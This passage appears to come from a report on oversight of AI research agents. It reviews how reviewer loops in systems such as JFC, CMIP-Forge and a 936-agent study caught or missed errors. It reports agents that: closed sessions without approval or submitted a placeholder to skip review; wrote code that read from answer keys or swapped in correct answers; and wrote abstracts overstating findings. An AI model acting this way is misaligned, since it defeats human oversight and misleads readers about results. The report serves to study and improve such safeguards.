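JFC's reviewers caught an important methodological error in a measurement that had no published result to check it against. The agents measured how particles branch off inside *jets*, the narrow sprays of particles that collisions produce. The first draft claimed that the data ruled out several standard simulation programs "at high significance". The reviewers traced the apparent significance to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties, and the worker had to withdraw the claim. The laboratory's t-test similarly overstates the evidence by ignoring a correlation.

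Another error was in the Higgs analysis's *goodness-of-fit* test, which measures how well a statistical model describes the data. A very small p-value means that the model fits badly. The worker had implemented the test wrongly, and it gave a p-value of about 0.99 for every fit. The worker eventually replaced it with a standard test, which gave 0.065 for the main fit, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

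A reviewer could have recognised this error from the output alone. When a model is right, its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only about one fit in a hundred should reach 0.99. JFC's red flags cover fits that are much too poor but not fits that are too good. A better safeguard would be to run each new test on data that the model clearly doesn't describe and check that it rejects the model.

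### A correction made after seeing the result

The most debatable episode is the late change in the Higgs signal strength from 0.34 to 1.20. Pairs of top quarks can look like Higgs events in the detector, so the fit has to estimate how many of them the data contain. The worker had let this number vary by an arbitrary 35% around the simulated prediction. It had also measured the number in a separate control region but had not used that measurement in the fit. When it added the measurement, the fit put the top-quark background at 65% of the prediction, give or take 8 percentage points. With fewer events attributed to background, more could be signal, so the estimated signal strength rose.

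Even a justified correction towards the expected value needs care, because the worker may have chosen which mistakes to look for based on the result. Suppose the true signal strength is 2 and the theory predicts 1. The analysis contains two mistakes, one that raises the result by 1 and one that lowers it by 1, so the first fit gives the correct value of 2. The worker expected 1, so it looks for a reason, then finds and removes the mistake that raises the result. The fit now gives 1, which is wrong but matches the theory, so the worker stops looking.

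Reporting both values, as Moreno and colleagues do, lets readers see how much depends on the change. A worker could also test the correction on simulated data with a signal of known size, where a better method should recover the signal more accurately whatever the real data contain. The worker should also search as hard for mistakes when the first result looks right as when it looks wrong.

The five reviewers of the earlier results, or the human at the gate, might have noticed the unused measurement and recognized it as a clue before the worker saw the full data. A deterministic check could also require a written reason for leaving any of the project's background measurements out of the fit. JFC has only two reviewers at the stage where the full result first appears, although late changes probably need more scrutiny than early ones.

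The agents also rebuilt the final statistical model in separate software used by the CMS collaboration, whose data they were analysing, and got the same results point by point. This is good evidence against implementation errors in the final fit, but the check would not catch a bad assumption, because rebuilding the earlier model would also have reproduced 0.34.

Moreno and colleagues then ran the same prompt once with GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Fable 5. All three results were compatible with the theory, but the Fable 5 run's best estimate of the signal strength was negative. With uncertainties this large, agreement with the theory is weak evidence that an analysis is right. Even the main result, 1.20 ± 1.13, is also compatible with no Higgs signal.

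### Climate analyses: a better ranking and a false criticism

Review corrected a methodological error in one of the seven CMIP-Forge analyses that Pantiukhin and colleagues describe. The worker was ranking ten climate models by how well they reproduce El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. It compared each model's variability with the observed variability period by period. But these models generate their own El Niños, which don't fall in the same years as the real ones, so the ranking penalised even good models for the mismatch in timing.

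After the reviewers intervened, the worker switched to sorting the observed and modelled values separately before calculating each model's error. If the observed variability in three successive periods is 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and a model produces 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the root-mean-square error is 0.33 when the values are compared period by period, but zero when both lists are sorted first. The switch changed which models ranked highest, and the worker based its projections to 2100 on the top three.

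The new ranking still measures only the amount of variability. In the observations, warm episodes tend to be stronger than cold ones, but in two of the three selected models, cold episodes tend to be stronger. Pantiukhin and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

Review also introduced errors into correct work. Pantiukhin and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes invent plausible physical constraints. When both reviewers made the same false criticism, the worker gave in and changed correct code.

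CMIP-Forge had two safeguards against this. It ran the reviewers on different companies' models, but they still agreed on a false finding. A rule that counts only findings raised by both reviewers would have treated that finding as especially reliable. CMIP-Forge also instructed the worker to reject any criticism that contradicts the statistics printed when the code runs, however authoritative it sounds. A similar written rule greatly reduced the damage in the false-blame experiment by Mao and colleagues, but didn't eliminate it.

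The instruction can help only when the statistics contradict the criticism. In the laboratory's second review round, the statistics would show a table with 12 rows, which appears to confirm the code reviewer's mistaken objection.

### Loops that end without approval

Five of the seven climate analyses ended without the reviewers approving the final code. In four of them, the worker acknowledged that at least one reviewer wanted a code change but closed the session without submitting a corrected version for review. In the fifth, an analysis of rainfall, the worker sent the reviewers a placeholder where the data processing should have been. Both reviewers correctly rejected it, and the worker went straight to its final answer.

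According to Pantiukhin and colleagues, the worker had done the rainfall calculations correctly earlier in the session, so the published numbers are real. But neither reviewer examined the code that produced them.

In one of the four unapproved analyses, on global temperature, the worker meant to choose the five climate models with the smallest errors, but it included the one that ranked seventh and left out the one that ranked fifth. It then used these five to calculate when the world will cross the 1.5°C and 2°C thresholds. Another review might not have caught the mistake, but a line of code that sorts the ten errors would have.

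CMIP-Forge's design made it easy to skip approval, because the reviewers are tools that the worker calls. The worker is supposed to continue until they approve, but it decides when to finish. In JFC, a separate orchestrator agent starts the next phase, so the worker can't advance its own analysis.

Pantiukhin and colleagues propose three remedies, none of which they have implemented or tested:

- **Evidence from reviewers.** A reviewer would have to support each criticism with something others can verify, such as a page of software documentation or a calculated value.
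- **Checks after each change.** The system would flag any result that a revision has moved an order of magnitude away from physically reasonable values.
- **An arbiter that runs experiments.** A separate agent would settle disputes between worker and reviewers by running small tests of its own.

In the laboratory, the code reviewer could meet the evidence requirement by citing the drop from 600 rows to 12, which is real but doesn't support its objection. Restoring the t-test on cells would raise t from 1.2 to 4.0, and a check for tenfold changes would miss that. The arbiter is the most promising remedy, because shuffling the diagnoses would show which test is sound.

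None of the three would stop a worker from closing the session early. To prevent that, the software would have to withhold the final report until the reviewers approve the exact version of the code that produced it, and pass the analysis to a person if they never do.

Even a review loop that enforces its final check can leave serious findings open. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a system that, like Gao and Xiao's, performs multiverse analyses, here of published finance papers. In the first round, the agent that audits the code found errors that needed fixing in 49 papers, and the worker had to fix them before those papers could pass the final check. The study reports that 108 serious findings were still open across 69 papers after the last round, and that 14 of the findings could change the estimates.

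In the same system, another agent judged whether each analytical choice was valid. With only the choices it judged valid, an average of 23% of the analyses supported the original finding, compared with 24% when all choices counted. This methodology review therefore made little difference overall, though the averages don't show how much it changed the results for any single paper.

### Five runs in which the reviewer reproduced every number

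*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports all five runs in its series, not just the best ones. The paper discloses that one was a pilot, which Fujimura decided to count after seeing three later results. In each run, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a question, analysed public data and wrote a paper. A reviewer using Claude Opus 5.5 received a copy of the draft with its code and records, reran the study and listed what it found. The first agent then had two hours to revise the paper.

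The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five runs, and in one the regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the original. The worker had therefore not invented or miscopied its results. But the reviewer reran the worker's own code, which, as Fujimura points out, is not an independent implementation. Rerunning code repeats any errors in it, so the laboratory's faulty join would produce 700 rows every time.

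The reviewer's main findings concerned interpretation. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned analyses that had come out differently. In another run, the worker tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. One of its planned controls was to shuffle the summaries among locations, which should remove any real benefit. The shuffled summaries changed the results about as much as the real ones did, but the abstract attributed the change to the satellite data. The worker had written a rule in advance for qualifying its conclusion in this situation but didn't apply it.

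This was the only one of 40 findings that the reviewer rated critical, and the worker rewrote its conclusion to say that it had not established a benefit. The case is relevant to the recommendation to shuffle the diagnoses in the laboratory's study, because a worker could run that check and ignore the result. The software should therefore stop the analysis when the check fails.

Fujimura's system also included a critic, a different OpenAI model that commented on the proposed questions before the main analysis began. In a study of Swiss crops, the worker had planned to calibrate and test its method with the same classified map, which would have hidden the map's errors. After the criticism, it switched to farmers' declarations. The reviewer of the finished draft then found that the worker had made the same kind of mistake again, using the declarations both as the truth and as the labels for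 auditing that truth.

The worker fully adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings, partly adopted 11 and rejected none. The record doesn't show whether the reviewer was at least partly right every time or the worker was too compliant to object.

No reviewer examined the code and records of the final versions. Models from two other companies later assessed the revised papers but read only the papers. Any error the worker introduced in its last revision would probably have gone unnoticed.

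*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) gives some idea of the risk, from a set of AI-run studies with many more review rounds. Claude models designed, ran and wrote up the research, and separate reviews continued until one approved it. Eight of the studies needed between 3 and 11 rounds, and another needed 21. Most of the later rejections concerned repairs that the worker had made to satisfy the previous round, which the paper describes as unreviewed claims themselves.

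The paper also stresses that the second-to-last round always produced substantive findings. This is limited evidence for repeated review, because a loop that stops at the first approval will nearly always have an objection in the round before. The faults in the repairs are better evidence, since they suggest that h, the number of new errors per round in the earlier formula, is not negligible. If so, a single round of review and revision, as in Fujimura's runs, is not enough.

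### Reading the paper, reading the code and running it

The largest record comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors posted on November 19, 2026, according to *No. 036* (Torres, 2026). Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, shared them on a common server and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies were experiments on small open-weight language models, so other agents could check them by running code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the results in detail.

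One laboratory's agents founded a journal in the last week, and it handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. Referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all submissions were faulty, a clean report from these referees would lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 45%.

Some of the referees' repeated objections may have been right. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but disclosing a weakness doesn't always remove it. The journal's editor, itself an agent, concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". In a review loop, a worker that disclosed a limitation would get the same objection again and learn that disclosure doesn't help.

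Reading the code worked much better in one episode. When the referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious mismatch between code and claim in each. A reviewer who read only the text could hardly have noticed these mismatches. In one submission, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

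Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The warning described a type of error and included no finding about that paper, but the description was enough for the agent to find its own error. Designers could try giving every worker such a description before it submits.

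*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a more systematic comparison by Luo and colleagues, in which auditors had to detect hidden methodological failures in AI-run research. With only the manuscript, they were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would give about 50%. Their accuracy was 81.5% when they also had records of the work.

Running code can also test a referee's criticism. In the 936-agent study, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

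Nearly a quarter of the decisive criticisms were therefore labelled "minor". JFC's arbiter can pass an analysis with minor findings still open, and many other loops sort findings by severity too. At least in this journal, the referees' grades were not reliable enough to be used this way. The major criticisms that didn't overturn the main conclusion may still have been valid. The scripts could also contain errors.

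Agents that recomputed main findings from the saved output files reproduced every claim they tested, much as Fujimura's reviewer did. Interpretation was again the weak point. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect exists. The laboratory could make the same mistake after fixing everything else, by concluding from its corrected t of 1.2 that the gene is equally active in patients and healthy people. A study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. Rerunning the script or shuffling the diagnoses wouldn't reveal this mistake.

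Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as rigorous but still in need of human guidance. The rigour rating comes from two Gemini models, which compared 202 of the studies with human preprints and rated the agents' papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale for both experimental rigour and matching claims to evidence. But these models, too, read only the text, and the high rating for matching claims to evidence is hard to reconcile with the finding that the agents misread 68% of null results. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

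### Errors by kind

The table lists the main errors in these records. Some fit neither of the two kinds defined at the start, because the code and the method were adequate and only the written conclusion was wrong. These are labeled errors of interpretation.

| Kind | Error | Who caught it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | JFC: goodness-of-fit test that every fit passed | Worker | After using it on several fits |
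| Implementation | CMIP-Forge: seventh-ranked climate model among the chosen five | Nobody during the run; the researchers report it | After the projections |
| Implementation | 936-agent study: code in three submissions that did not do what the papers claimed | Agent editor, by reading the code | Before publication |
| Implementation or method, depending on the plan | 936-agent study: benchmark answers leaked into an experiment | Worker, after a general warning | After submission |
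| Method | JFC: incomplete correction behind the low Z boson width | Worker, which did not fix it | In its report |
| Method | JFC: arbitrary assumption about the top-quark background | Worker | After seeing the full data |
| Method | JFC: correlated uncertainties oversimplified, leading to a false exclusion claim | Reviewers | First draft |
| Method | CMIP-Forge: ranking that penalised climate models for the timing of El Niño | Reviewers | Before the projections |
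| Method | Fujimura: farmers' declarations used as both truth and audit labels | Reviewer | First draft |
| Interpretation | Fujimura: failed control ignored in the abstract | Reviewer | First draft |
| Interpretation | Fujimura: abstract led with the largest of four estimates | Reviewer | First draft |
| Interpretation | 936-agent study: non-significant results presented as proof of no effect | The study's analysis of 552 abstracts | After the agents had written them |
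| Caused by review | CMIP-Forge: correct code changed after a shared false criticism | Researchers | After the run |
| Review bypassed | CMIP-Forge: placeholder submitted instead of the real code | Both reviewers, but the worker finished anyway | During review |
| Review bypassed | CMIP-Forge: four sessions closed without a second review | Researchers, from the session records | After the run |
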